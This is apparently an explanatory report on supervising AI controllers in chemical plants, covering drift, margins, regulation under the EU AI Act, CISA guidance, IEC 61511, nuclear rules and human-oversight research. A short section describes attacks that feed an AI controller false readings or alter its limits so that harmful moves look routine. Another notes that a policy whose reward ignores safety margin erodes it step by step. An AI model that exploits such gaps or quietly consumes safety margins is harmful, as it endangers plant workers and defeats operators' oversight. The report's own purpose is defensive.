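Installing an update on one unit first helps if the flaw shows up quickly, but not much if the flaw appears only in a rare heatwave, because the other 19 units will have the update long before one occurs. To handle such flaws, the site needs a way to run some units without the AI and enough people who know how to do it.

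### A plant that changes after training

A policy learns from a simulator or from past records of the plant, but the plant keeps changing. Deposits build up in heat exchangers, catalysts weaken, suppliers change the feed and maintenance crews replace parts. Engineers call the resulting mismatch model drift, although the change is often in the plant rather than the model.

Monaca's coke traps show how slowly and quietly a plant can change. The site opened in 2022, but Shell did not decide to clean the traps until early April 2025, after inspecting one during a planned outage, according to WPXI's *Federal investigators release final report on explosion, fire at Shell Polymers Monaca* (2026). A controller trained on data from the first year would have been running a somewhat different plant by the third year.

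Feedback hides the early stages of a fault. For example, a simplified controller has learned that opening a steam valve by 1 point warms a column by 0.5 degrees. The column is 3 degrees too cold, so the controller opens the valve by 6 points. If deposits have halved the effect of the steam, the column warms by only 1.5 degrees. The controller measures the remaining error and opens the valve by another 3 points, and so on until the temperature is right. The correction takes longer, but the operator still sees the column reach its target.

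The opposite change is more dangerous. If the controller learned that figure while the heat exchanger was dirty, and maintenance workers then clean it so well that each point of valve opening adds 1.1 degrees, the same 6 points warm the column by 6.6 degrees, leaving it 3.6 degrees too hot. The controller then closes the valve by 7.2 points, which cools the column by 7.9 degrees and leaves it 4.3 degrees too cold. Each swing is 20% larger than the last. In this example, the swings die out if the valve's real effect is less than twice the learned one and grow if it is more.

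A controller can therefore seem to work well for months and then become unstable after a small further change, or after a repair that everyone thought was an improvement. Real policies use many measurements and usually act more gently than this one, which gives them a larger stability margin. Conventional controllers have the same weakness, since their tuning and models also go out of date, but an engineer can recalculate three PID settings on paper, while a neural network has to be retrained and retested.

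Engineers can catch this kind of drift early by comparing the controller's predictions with what happens. If a steam adjustment that should warm the column by 3 degrees now warms it by 4.2, the steam's effect is 40% stronger than predicted. That is still well short of the point where the swings grow, so there is time to retrain the policy. Watching only the column's temperature would give a much later warning.

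Gradual comparison won't show how the policy behaves in a state that was absent from its training. A once-in-a-decade cold spell, for example, may combine readings that each appeared in training but never together. In such states, limits on what the controller can do matter more than monitoring, because the first sign of trouble may be the harmful action itself.

### Running closer to the limits

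Companies often use steadier control to run a plant closer to its limits, which leaves less margin if control fails. Suppose a vessel must stay below 10 bar and the plant makes more money at higher pressure. Under manual control the pressure varies by up to 1 bar from its average, so operators keep the average at 8.5 bar. An AI controller holds the pressure within 0.2 bar of the setpoint, so the company raises the setpoint to 9.5 bar. On an ordinary day the peak rises only slightly, from 9.5 to 9.7 bar.

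Then the cooling fails and the pressure rises by 0.1 bar a minute. The vessel would have taken 15 minutes to reach the limit from 8.5 bar, but it takes only 5 minutes from 9.5 bar. The AI has not made an error, and its average performance is excellent, but the operator has lost two-thirds of the time available to respond. A response that takes 12 minutes would have worked before and is now too slow, so the operator's probability of failure in the LOPA rises from perhaps 1 in 10 to 1.

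Any improvement in control, whether or not it comes from AI, creates this choice between a safer plant and a more profitable one. The company can also split the gain, as Google did in its data centres. For example, moving the setpoint only to 9.0 bar keeps 10 of the 15 minutes.

The danger is that nobody deliberately decides to give up spare time. A policy whose reward gives spare time no value uses it up in small steps, each within the limits. Whoever approves the limits should therefore check how many minutes of spare time each one leaves, as well as whether the equipment can withstand it.

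### A wider target for attackers

An AI controller usually needs more connections than the control loops it replaces. The plant may send measurements to another computer or a cloud service, which sends back commands. Each connection gives an attacker another possible way in. Engineers also occasionally load new versions of the policy, which an attacker could alter before they reach the plant.

Plants faced attacks long before they had AI controllers. By 2010, Stuxnet had falsified control-room displays. In the 2017 Triton attack, intruders got into the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The safety controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, which exposed the intrusion. These attacks show that outsiders can reach both the operator's screens and the last automatic safeguard.

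A LOPA can't easily include such events because its probabilities describe accidental faults. A pump failure and a stuck shutdown valve are very unlikely to happen by accident on the same night. But an attacker who can reach the AI controller, the dashboard and the shutdown system can disable all three together, so the 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 no longer apply. Keeping the shutdown system off the network that the AI uses is therefore more important than its effect on ordinary failures would suggest.

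A subtler attack would leave the AI running and feed it false readings, or slightly change the limits it operates within. The controller would then cause damage through moves that looked routine. An operator used to seeing moves they didn't fully understand would have trouble telling the harmful ones from the normal ones.

### What four quiet years can show

ENEOS Materials reports more than four years without problems caused by its AI model. A record of that length is strong evidence against frequent failures, but very weak evidence about rare accidents.

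If accidents happen at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, the chance of seeing none in $T$ years is

$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

For four years, this gives:

| True rate | Chance of four years without an accident |
|---|---|
| Once in 2 years | 14% |
| Once in 10 years | 67% |
| Once in 100 years | 96% |
| Once in 1,000 years | 99.6% |
| Once in 10,000 years | 99.96% |

A plant that averages one accident every 10 years has about a two in three chance of going four years without one. Four years without an accident can therefore rule out only very high accident rates. By the usual 5% standard, the highest annual rate $\lambda$ compatible with that record solves $e^{-4\lambda} = 0.05$, which gives $\lambda \approx 3/4$, or one accident every 16 months.

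The record provides almost no evidence on the distinction that matters in the LOPA example, whether the rate is one accident in 1,000 years or one in 10,000. An engineer who initially thought the two rates equally likely should, after four years without an accident, raise the probability of the lower rate only to 50.1%.

Waiting longer won't solve the problem. To show by the same standard that accidents happen less than once in 10,000 years, a company would need about 30,000 years without one. Showing that the AI fails less than once in 100 years, as the break-even case required, would take 300 years without a failure on one column, or four years on 75. If all 75 ran the same software in the same mild climate, their combined record would overstate the evidence, because none of them would have tested the flaw that appears in a heatwave.

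Shell's 19 successes in a row at Monaca were not good evidence that the procedure was safe enough for a potentially fatal hazard. If the operation had gone wrong 1 time in 20 on average, there would have been a 38% chance of 19 straight successes. Even at 1 in 7, the chance would have been about 5%.

Companies can learn much more by testing each layer separately. By the 5% standard, 29 successful drills in a row are enough to show that operators fail at most 1 time in 10, and 299 successful tests in a row that a shutdown system fails at most 1 time in 100. Bridges and colleagues collected 98 drills with no failures, which suggests a failure rate below about 3%, but only for operators who did not have to notice the problem themselves. A plant with an AI controller would need drills in which operators have to notice the problem after hours of watching the AI run the plant.

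A plant can also count more frequent events, such as the times the AI reached one of its limits, the trips that followed, and the upsets that an operator caught late. Fifty late catches in a year would be a clear warning, even if none led to an accident.

Testing each layer separately can't show that the layers are independent. To test independence, engineers have to create a shared fault on purpose. On a simulator that includes the real control logic, they can freeze one level sensor's reading at 50%, let the vessel fill, and check whether the AI, the operator's screen and the shutdown system all fail to register the rising level.

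## What do laws and official guidance ask of the human supervisor?

A plant can test whether its operators would catch an AI controller's failure in time, but few rules require it to. The European Union's AI Act, the broadest law on the subject, requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee and stop them. Those requirements don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and they probably don't cover most AI controllers in chemical plants. American rules for conventional nuclear reactors are much stricter and require a licensed person at the controls, who must keep passing tests.

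### Article 14 in a control room

Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, mainly concerns the provider, the company that develops the AI system or sells it under its own name. The deployer is the company that uses the system, here the plant. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, and that the oversight measures suit its risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build these measures into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out. For example, a provider might limit how far its controller can move a valve, and tell the plant to keep someone on shift who can run the unit by hand.

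The article then lists five things that the product must enable the people in charge of oversight to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Clause (a) is about understanding what the system can and can't do, and monitoring it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. On a distillation column, the operator would need to know which feeds and weather the training simulator covered, and how far the AI may move each valve. A list of limits isn't enough to detect anomalies. In the leaking tank example, only the valve position or the mass balance revealed the leak. The clause doesn't specify any display, so a lot depends on what the supplier chooses to show.

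Clause (b) is about staying aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It mentions systems that give information or recommendations in particular, which fits advisory mode better than autonomous mode. Awareness is also a weak remedy, since many of the students Manzey and colleagues tested accepted a wrong diagnosis despite a warning.

Clause (c) requires that people be able to interpret the output correctly. An AI controller's output is a stream of setpoints or valve moves. If the steam valve opens from 40% to 46%, the operator has to judge whether the AI is responding to cold rain or to a failing sensor. The clause takes account of the interpretation tools available, so it doesn't clearly require a tool that can tell those two cases apart.

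Under clause (d), people must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse what it does. Reversal has physical limits on a process plant. An operator can return a valve to its earlier position, but liquid that has already collected in a vessel stays there until it is drained.

Clause (e) requires a way to intervene, or to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. If an operator stops an AI that controls a distillation column, feed keeps arriving and the reboiler keeps heating, so something else has to take over the valves. Leaving them where they are may be safe for an hour on a steady column but unsafe within minutes if the AI was halfway through a correction. The supplier and the plant therefore have to work out a safe state for each unit. The clause also sets no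 time requirement, so a button that hands back control within a second could satisfy it whether the operator then has four minutes or 40 to steady the process.

The deployer is mostly responsible for the human supervisors. Article 26 requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

### When an AI controller counts as high-risk

These duties apply only to high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. The first applies when the AI is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or is itself such a product, and the product needs a third-party assessment before sale. These laws cover pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, both common in chemical plants.

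The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, defines a safety component as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. The supplier decides the intended purpose. A system meant only for optimisation or automation does not meet the first condition, but it is still a safety component if its failure endangers people or property.

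The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published before the amendment, illustrate this with an AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Although saving fuel isn't a safety function, the AI is a safety component if its failure could lead to carbon monoxide, a fire or an explosion. An AI that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because its failure would mean a cold house or a higher bill.

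By that reasoning, an AI controller on a butadiene column could be a safety component too. But the AI has to be part of a regulated product, and software that a plant connects to its own DCS may not be part of anything a manufacturer sold as one product. The danger from a failure must also be more than theoretical, and a supplier could argue that an independent trip would stop the upset. The better a plant's automatic protection, the less the Act may require of the person watching. That is reasonable for an explosion the trip would prevent, but it doesn't address upsets that the trip doesn't cover.

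The draft is much clearer about AI that performs a protective function. A system that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown is a safety component, and so is one that monitors gas concentrations and orders a shutdown.

The July amendment moved machinery to a list of products to which Article 14 does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

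The other route is critical infrastructure, which covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical production isn't on the list. Under the draft guidelines, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a government must also have designated the company using the AI as a "critical entity" under another EU law. Two water companies could therefore run identical controllers with only one of them covered.

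Examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* help with the simpler cases. An AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network is in scope. A program that forecasts electricity demand is out of scope, because other systems handle safety. But two of the electricity examples are hard to reconcile. An AI that detects anomalies in grid data is in scope if it supports decisions on load, stability or shutdown, but out of scope if it detects them for a person to check. A company selling early warnings to control rooms could use these examples to argue that its product is in scope or that it isn't.

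The guidelines are not binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. For now, an AI controller that optimises a chemical column behind independent trips most likely falls outside Article 14. The site must still comply with other laws. For instance, the EU's Seveso III directive requires companies that hold large amounts of dangerous substances to take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents, regardless of how the plant is controlled.

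### The dates now in force

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for critical infrastructure and August 2027 for regulated products. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the first deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The official reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

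| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| Since 2 February 2025, in weaker form since 27 July 2026 | Duty to support staff's knowledge of AI, for all AI systems |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules, including Article 14, for critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, and the matching rules for machinery |

The duty in the first row is light, but it may be the only one of the three that affects an AI controller at an ordinary chemical plant. Companies used to have to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. Under the European Union regulation, they must now take measures to support that knowledge, but they expressly do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

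Systems already on the market get a long exemption. If a supplier lawfully sells one unit of a controller before the relevant date, it can go on selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new rules, until it significantly changes the design. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

This fits learned controllers badly. At Yokkaichi, engineers put a new version into service within months of the first trial. It is unclear whether retraining a policy without changing its structure counts as a significant change of design. If it does, a plant in Europe could lose its exemption by retraining a controller that had drifted, which would give it a perverse reason to delay retraining.

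### The December 2025 principles

Cybersecurity agencies have published advice specifically for industrial control. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance written jointly by agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment.

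They are more cautious than Article 14 about human decisions. They advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment when there is no human in the loop, and warn that with such systems "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". Where an AI is changing the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to determine when a person must step in. For example, an AI controller on a column could run freely while two level gauges agree to within 5%, and wait for the operator when they differ by more.

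CISA and its partners also advise companies to send data out of the plant network for an AI to use, without giving the AI lasting access back in. That works for a program that predicts when a pump will need repair. But a controller hosted in the cloud has to send commands back every few minutes, so using one goes against this advice.

Under the advice on fail-safes, a company should make sure that any process run by AI can revert to conventional automation or manual operation, and should set the performance and safety thresholds that trigger the switch. It should also add AI failures, and the steps for bypassing the AI, to its existing safety and emergency procedures. At Yokkaichi, the only fallback is manual operation, so following this advice means keeping people who can run the process by hand.

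The principles treat drift as a normal risk. Models become less accurate when they receive data unlike their training data, which can happen when the production process changes. The remedies are to log the AI's inputs and outputs, set safe operating bounds, and keep validating the model. CISA also wants companies to compare false alarms with how often real problems occur.

The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They recommend training people to check its output by other means, including their own senses, and to know what to do when it is wrong, but they give no figure for how much manual practice is enough. They also list maintaining human training as a benefit of keeping people in the loop. That is plausible if operators make some of the decisions, but much less so if they only watch, judging by the experiments in which people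 improved at the actions they carried out themselves.

The firmest statement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can produce plausible but false information. Honeywell's use of a small language model to convert written procedures, which experts then verify, seems compatible with this. The statement is harder to reconcile with Alhazmi's experiment, in which models decided during an upset whether to cut production or shut the plant down.

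The December 2025 principles are still more specific than the EU texts of 2026 about how to supervise an AI that is moving valves. The EU texts mostly settle which systems the law covers and when it starts to apply to them.

### Functional-safety standards

Functional safety is the engineering of automatic systems that must work when a hazard arises. Regulators such as HSE treat its main standard for process plants, IEC 61511, as good practice, though it is not a law. The standard is mostly about proving that equipment works. A company first decides how much it must reduce each hazard's risk and how much of that reduction a safety instrumented system should provide. It must then build each safety function to a matching safety integrity level (SIL). A SIL 1 function may fail between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 of the times it is needed, and a SIL 2 function between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

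Engineers support these figures with calculation and regular tests. If a part develops hidden failures at a rate of $\lambda$ a year and staff test it every $T$ years, its average probability of failing on demand is about

$$\text{PFD} \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

because a hidden failure lasts, on average, for half the time between tests. A shutdown valve that sticks once in 50 years and gets a test every year has a PFD of 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01. If the plant saves money by testing every two years, the figure doubles.

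This arithmetic suits parts that wear out, such as valves. Software fails because of flaws in its design, so the standards rely on careful specification, review and testing instead. A reviewer can check little of a neural network line by line against a specification. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the parent standard, advised against using AI to correct faults in functions of SIL 2 and above.

An AI controller therefore normally belongs in the ordinary control system, where IEC 61511 sets fewer requirements. But unless a company has built that system to the safety standard, it may not assume that the system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. In the earlier risk calculation, an AI controller could fail no more than once in 100 years if it was to make up for an operator whose response had become worthless. A company following IEC 61511 couldn't use that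 figure for a control system not built to the safety standard, however good the AI's record looked.

IEC 61511 also covers people, though in less depth. Companies must train operators in what the safety system does and when to trip it by hand. Operators must normally also have a way to trip the equipment manually without going through the safety system's own logic. For the column, that might be a button wired to cut the heat to the reboiler. Such a button is more dependable than an icon on the AI's dashboard because it still works if the software has frozen.

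Standards for AI inside safety functions are at an earlier stage. In 2024, ISO and IEC published a technical report, TR 5469, that sorts uses of AI by how directly they affect safety. One category covers AI that can indirectly affect a safety function without being part of it, and a column controller that causes extra trips would fit there. The report contains no requirements, and the technical specification meant to supply them, TS 22440, was still in draft in 2025. In December 2025, CISA and its partners listed the lack of AI standards for operational technology as a problem and warned that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

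### Nuclear power

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long required a licensed operator to be at the controls of a conventional American power reactor whenever it is running, with a senior operator in the control room. Only licensed operators and supervised trainees may work the controls that change the reactor's power. To get a licence, candidates must pass a written examination and an operating test. Licence holders take another operating test every year and another written examination every two years.

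According to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026), those rules also prohibit load following, in which a plant changes its output automatically in response to outside signals. A grid computer therefore may not raise or lower a conventional reactor's output the way the AI at Yokkaichi adjusts its valves.

Part 53, a newer set of rules that companies can choose instead of the older licensing routes, is more flexible. It took effect on 29 April 2026 (American Action Forum, 2026). It permits load following if the plant has measures to stop demands for output from threatening safe operation. It also lets a company propose its own number of licensed operators, based on analysis.

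The largest change is for plants that the law firm Perkins Coie calls "self-reliant-mitigation facilities". The designer of such a plant must show that it meets the safety criteria without relying on any human action to limit an accident. The plant can then use "generally licensed" operators, whom the company must still train and examine, instead of operators the NRC licenses individually. PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* adds that the rule contemplates remote operation and smaller crews.

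Part 53 relaxes the requirement for individually licensed people only after the designer has shown that the plant doesn't need them in an accident. To copy this arrangement, a chemical company would have to show that automatic protection alone could handle every serious upset. Many companies couldn't, because they count on an operator's response to an alarm as one of their protection layers.

The American rules are still changing. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* quotes the NRC's chairman on a separate framework for microreactors. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing that the agency proposed in July.

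### Present, able to act, or shown to succeed

A rule can require that a person be present, that the person be able to intervene, or that someone show the person would intervene successfully. Only the third requirement directly addresses the case of an operator who is present and has a stop button but acts too late.

| Rule | Must a person be present? | Must they be able to act? | Must anyone show success? |
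|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Someone must be able to oversee the system in use, from no fixed place | Yes, including override and stop | No set test |
| December 2025 principles (voluntary) | Advised for critical decisions | Advised, with a fallback to conventional or manual control | Tests for the AI, training for people |
| IEC 61511 | No general rule | Normally, through a manual trip | Yes for the equipment, training for people |
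| US rules for conventional reactors | Yes, at the controls | Yes | Yes, through examinations and operating tests |
| Part 53, self-reliant plants | More flexible, possibly remote | Safety in an accident can't depend on it | Yes for the design, with nobody acting; operators also take examinations |

Only the nuclear rules require operators to pass examinations. Candidates in a simulator know that something is about to go wrong, so the examinations show that operators can handle a fault when they are looking for one. This is weaker evidence that they would notice a fault after months without one beside an AI controller.

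### Can a company comply on paper?

Critics of the AI Act worry that oversight will become a formality. One commentator in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people see it as "a panacea" and stop worrying about an AI once a human is looking over it. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, focus on clause (b), which covers automation bias. The Act requires providers to make awareness of the bias possible, but it unevenly divides the responsibility for reducing it between providers and deployers. A provider can put a warning in the manual but can't control whether the plant gives one operator four units to watch on a night shift.

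A supplier and a plant could produce a document for each of the five clauses without anyone checking whether the operator would notice a stuck level sensor in time to use the stop button. The supplier could list the AI controller's limits, add a page on automation bias, and put an explanation panel and a stop button on the screen. The plant could then name the shift operator as the overseer and file a training certificate.

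Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", so an authority has grounds to reject a button that nobody could use in time. The article also treats oversight as one safeguard among several, aimed particularly at risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been met. The amended Act directs the Commission to issue guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, including Article 14. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has already written a guide on human oversight.

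More guidance will help only if it requires results. For example, an authority could ask a plant to freeze a level reading on its simulator without warning the shift, then report how many operators noticed and how long they took. The word "effectively" allows that request. But until a guideline or standard makes it explicit, a supplier can reasonably expect authorities to ask for the manual instead.

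## When does watching count as oversight?

Watching counts as oversight only if it makes harm less likely. Researchers largely agree on the conditions for that, but the evidence on how to meet them is patchy, and much of it comes from short experiments with students.

Suppose the level gauge at the base of a distillation column sticks at 50% at 1 a.m. Liquid keeps collecting, and the true level rises by 5 points an hour. At 9 a.m. it will reach 90% and start to damage the trays inside. An AI controls the column, and one operator watches the column and other units until 6 a.m. The operator therefore has five hours to notice the fault, which is enough time.

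### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person has:

- causal power, the ability to change the system or its effects enough to matter
- epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation to recognise the risk and know what would reduce it
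- self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it out, which requires being alert and free to act
- fitting intentions, a real wish to reduce the risk.

A stop button doesn't guarantee causal power. Sterz and colleagues don't count "pseudo-options" as causal power, such as the emergency button at Buncefield that didn't work. The column's button may work, but the liquid will keep rising if pressing it returns control of the level to a conventional loop that uses the same stuck gauge.

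Epistemic access doesn't have to be perfect. If a gauge sticks, the operator needs to know that the reading is wrong and that cutting the feed would help, but not why the gauge stuck.

Their account of self-control makes whoever designs the job partly responsible for effective oversight. If the work is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the oversight is ineffective, however conscientious the person is. Watching a steady column at 3 a.m. may well be that dull.

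An operator's intentions can fall short of what oversight requires without any malice. The operator is supposed to keep the column both safe and productive, which Sterz and colleagues would call a role conflict. Operators who cut the feed on a suspicion lose product and will have to explain why to the morning shift.

A plant needs all four conditions to hold on the same night. If each held independently on 90% of nights, all four would hold on only about 66% of nights (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The true figure could be higher because the conditions probably tend to fail together, since a tired operator also takes in less.

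Sterz and colleagues don't define how much power and knowledge is "sufficient", because different settings need different amounts. That is fair for a general theory, but whoever runs a plant has to decide which faults its operators should catch, how often and how quickly.

### From noticing to acting

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight as a loop. The person monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides whether to act, intervenes if necessary, and then monitors the effect. They list three preconditions for monitoring and two for intervening, which makes it easier to find where a night shift would fail:

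| Precondition | What the operator needs | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Information is available | Flows in and out, beside the level | The screen shows only the level |
| The operator detects it | To notice that more liquid enters than leaves | Another unit's alarm takes up the hour |
| The operator interprets it correctly | To suspect the level gauge | The operator blames a flow meter |
| The operator is able to act | Authority to stop the AI, and skill to run the column | The operator has to phone a manager first |
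| The intervention is feasible | A way to control the level without the gauge | Every control option uses the stuck gauge |

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three levels of ambition. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection requires the person to notice that the AI is wrong while it is still running. Synergy also requires the person not to intervene when the AI is right, so that the person and the AI do better together than either would alone.

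The stuck gauge requires error detection, because the AI is unlikely to hand over control. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns against relying on handover. Automated systems often can't assess the limits of their own competence, and even a system that registers high uncertainty may have no way to pass control to a person. On the column, the AI's confidence may stay high all night, because the gauge's 50% reading looks normal.

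### A safe fallback and a planned handover

A safe fallback state gives the operator causal power even before they know what is wrong. For the column, engineers could program one command that starts total reflux, which means stopping the feed and both products and returning all the condensed liquid to the column. With almost nothing entering or leaving, the level stops rising, although nobody yet knows how high it is. The plant loses production, but someone has time to check the level at the column itself.

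The case for such a fallback rests more on engineering than on psychology, and a plant can test the fallback by using it. The test should include a failed sensor, since the fallback has to work even when readings are wrong. It should also measure how long a restart takes, because operators will hesitate to stop the AI if that means losing a whole day's production.

A planned handover helps when the AI, or software that monitors it, detects a problem. The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 shows the danger of an abrupt handover. As EDPS recounts, ice disrupted the airspeed readings and the autopilot disengaged. The pilots, who lacked training for that situation, did not recognise that the aircraft had stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Operators of a column have more time to react than pilots do, but an AI controller could also hand back control just as the instruments become unreliable.

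In a better handover, the AI would first hold the column steady for a fixed period. The screen would list the doubtful reading, the setpoints that the AI had changed in the past hour and how far each valve was from its limit. The operator would then confirm that they had taken control. If nobody confirmed, for example because the operator had fallen asleep or left the room, the column would move to its fallback state. There is little direct evidence for this design, so a plant should time the handover with its own crews.

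### Regular manual running

An operator who can stop the AI but can't run the column can do little beyond triggering the fallback. Operators who regularly run the column manually keep the skill to do so, and their knowledge of how the process responds is more current.

Manual practice need not cost much. If ten operators each run the column by hand for four hours a month, the AI is off for 40 of about 730 hours, and the company gives up roughly 5.5% of what the AI saves. If the column needs adjusting every 15 minutes, each operator makes 16 rounds of adjustment a month. That is far fewer than the 672 in the earlier example of fully manual work, but more than twice the seven that remained when the AI was off for only 1% of the time, though nobody has shown that 16 is enough.

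Research on refresher training is limited but encouraging. A review of skill loss in highly automated work found that even minor refreshers have an effect (Ruhr University Bochum, 2022). Motivation, experience and general cognitive ability also helped people retain complex skills.

*What should I do now?* reports two field studies in the chemical industry. In one, 24 trainee technicians practised emergencies in virtual reality. They made fewer errors and responded faster. In the other, 45 people played short training games at work and then used teamwork skills more. Both studies were small, and trainees may respond differently from veterans. According to the paper, the chemical industry has no standard for refresher training like those in aviation and shipping, so each company has to decide how much practice is enough.

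Running the real column manually mostly gives operators practice in calm conditions, because no sensible manager would switch off the AI during a storm for training. Operators need a simulator to practise handling a storm.

### Training on failures of the automation

Simulator training often covers faults in the plant, such as a broken pump. Operators who oversee an AI controller also need to practise with automation that makes mistakes.

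In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this on 24 engineering students, later excluding one. The task resembled the spacecraft simulation that Manzey and colleagues used, with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. All the students were told that the aid could fail. In training, it worked perfectly for half of them and missed two of ten faults for the rest, and the experimenter told each student in this second group which faults they had caught.

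In the test that followed, the aid worked properly for nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice the missed fault before the system reached an extreme state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed faults in training. The latter group had also been checking the readings more often, about 19 times a minute compared with 14.

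The benefit was narrow, however. At the end of the test the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. Students who had experienced missed alarms had learned not to rely on the aid to raise an alarm, but they still trusted its diagnoses. Operators of an AI controller would therefore need to practise each kind of failure separately, for example a frozen sensor, a wrong diagnosis and a series of control actions that each look harmless but slowly fill a vessel.

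The advantage was also gone by the second missed fault, when both groups did about equally well. One real failure had apparently taught the untrained students the same lesson. It is much better for plant operators to learn it from a failure on a simulator. But the students were trained and tested in one session, so the experiment can't show whether the lesson lasts for months.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier research, concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, even in experts. The success with missed alarms suggests that this conclusion is too broad for that kind of error, but it fits well with the 74% who followed the wrong diagnosis.

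Operators also need to learn which checks would reveal a fault. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people who oversaw an AI that wrote software. The participants were confident but missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could expose a particular fault. On the column, glancing across the screens is a generic check, whereas comparing the liquid entering with the liquid leaving would expose the stuck gauge.

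### Attention and the willingness to stop the AI

Airport luggage screening offers a way to keep people attentive when real problems are rare. Threat Image Projection software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable times and immediately shows screeners whether they caught each one. The EDPS recommends this kind of exercise and "awareness checkpoints", short tasks that make people recheck the state of the system. For example, a night operator might have to estimate a level from the flows before seeing the gauge reading.

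EDPS describes the method but gives no figures for how much it improves detection. Checkpoints could also become a nuisance that people click through, especially if they interrupt work on another unit. A plant should vary them and drop any that never reveal a lapse.

The job also affects attention. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on research in work psychology to argue that people need to find their contribution meaningful. An operator who helps to set limits and review the AI's behaviour has a better reason to pay attention to what it does than one who only watches.

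Even an alert operator may choose not to intervene. In Poland, job advisers were allowed to override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into categories, but EDPS reports that some managers discouraged or prohibited it. EDPS also cites experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, who tended to put their company's interests above fairness. These examples come from offices, but a control room has a similar conflict between production and safety.

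A company can make it easier to stop the AI by stating in writing that operators may do so on suspicion, without calling anyone first. Sterz and colleagues point out that having to justify one's actions can sharpen attention, but that requiring a report for each override can deter people from overriding a system. A fairer rule would require a short note both when an operator stops the AI and when a later review finds that someone should have stopped it.

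### Drills that measure detection

A training certificate doesn't show whether an operator would catch a stuck gauge. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists with tests in which people monitor a system for a set time while assessors record whether they detect errors and intervene correctly. According to the paper, such tests require a lot of expertise. They seem worth the trouble for industrial plants, because plants often already have a simulator and a list of dangerous faults.

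In a surprise drill like the frozen level reading suggested earlier, assessors should record how long the operator takes to notice, how the operator responds, and any needless stops. The drill should be run on the simulator, because injecting a false reading into the live control system would be dangerous if an operator or a control loop responded to it.

Detection rates are imprecise when they are based on a small number of injected faults. If a crew catches 16 of 20, its measured rate is 80%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Faults are also more common in drills than in real operation, so crews probably do better in drills.

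Records from real shifts can supplement drills. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) suggests tracking the quality of overrides, how often people escalate a concern, near misses, and whether reviewers could change the outcome. It warns that a recorded human review may be poor evidence that anyone could have stopped the harm. Field evidence is especially valuable because most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes.

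### The arithmetic of rare errors

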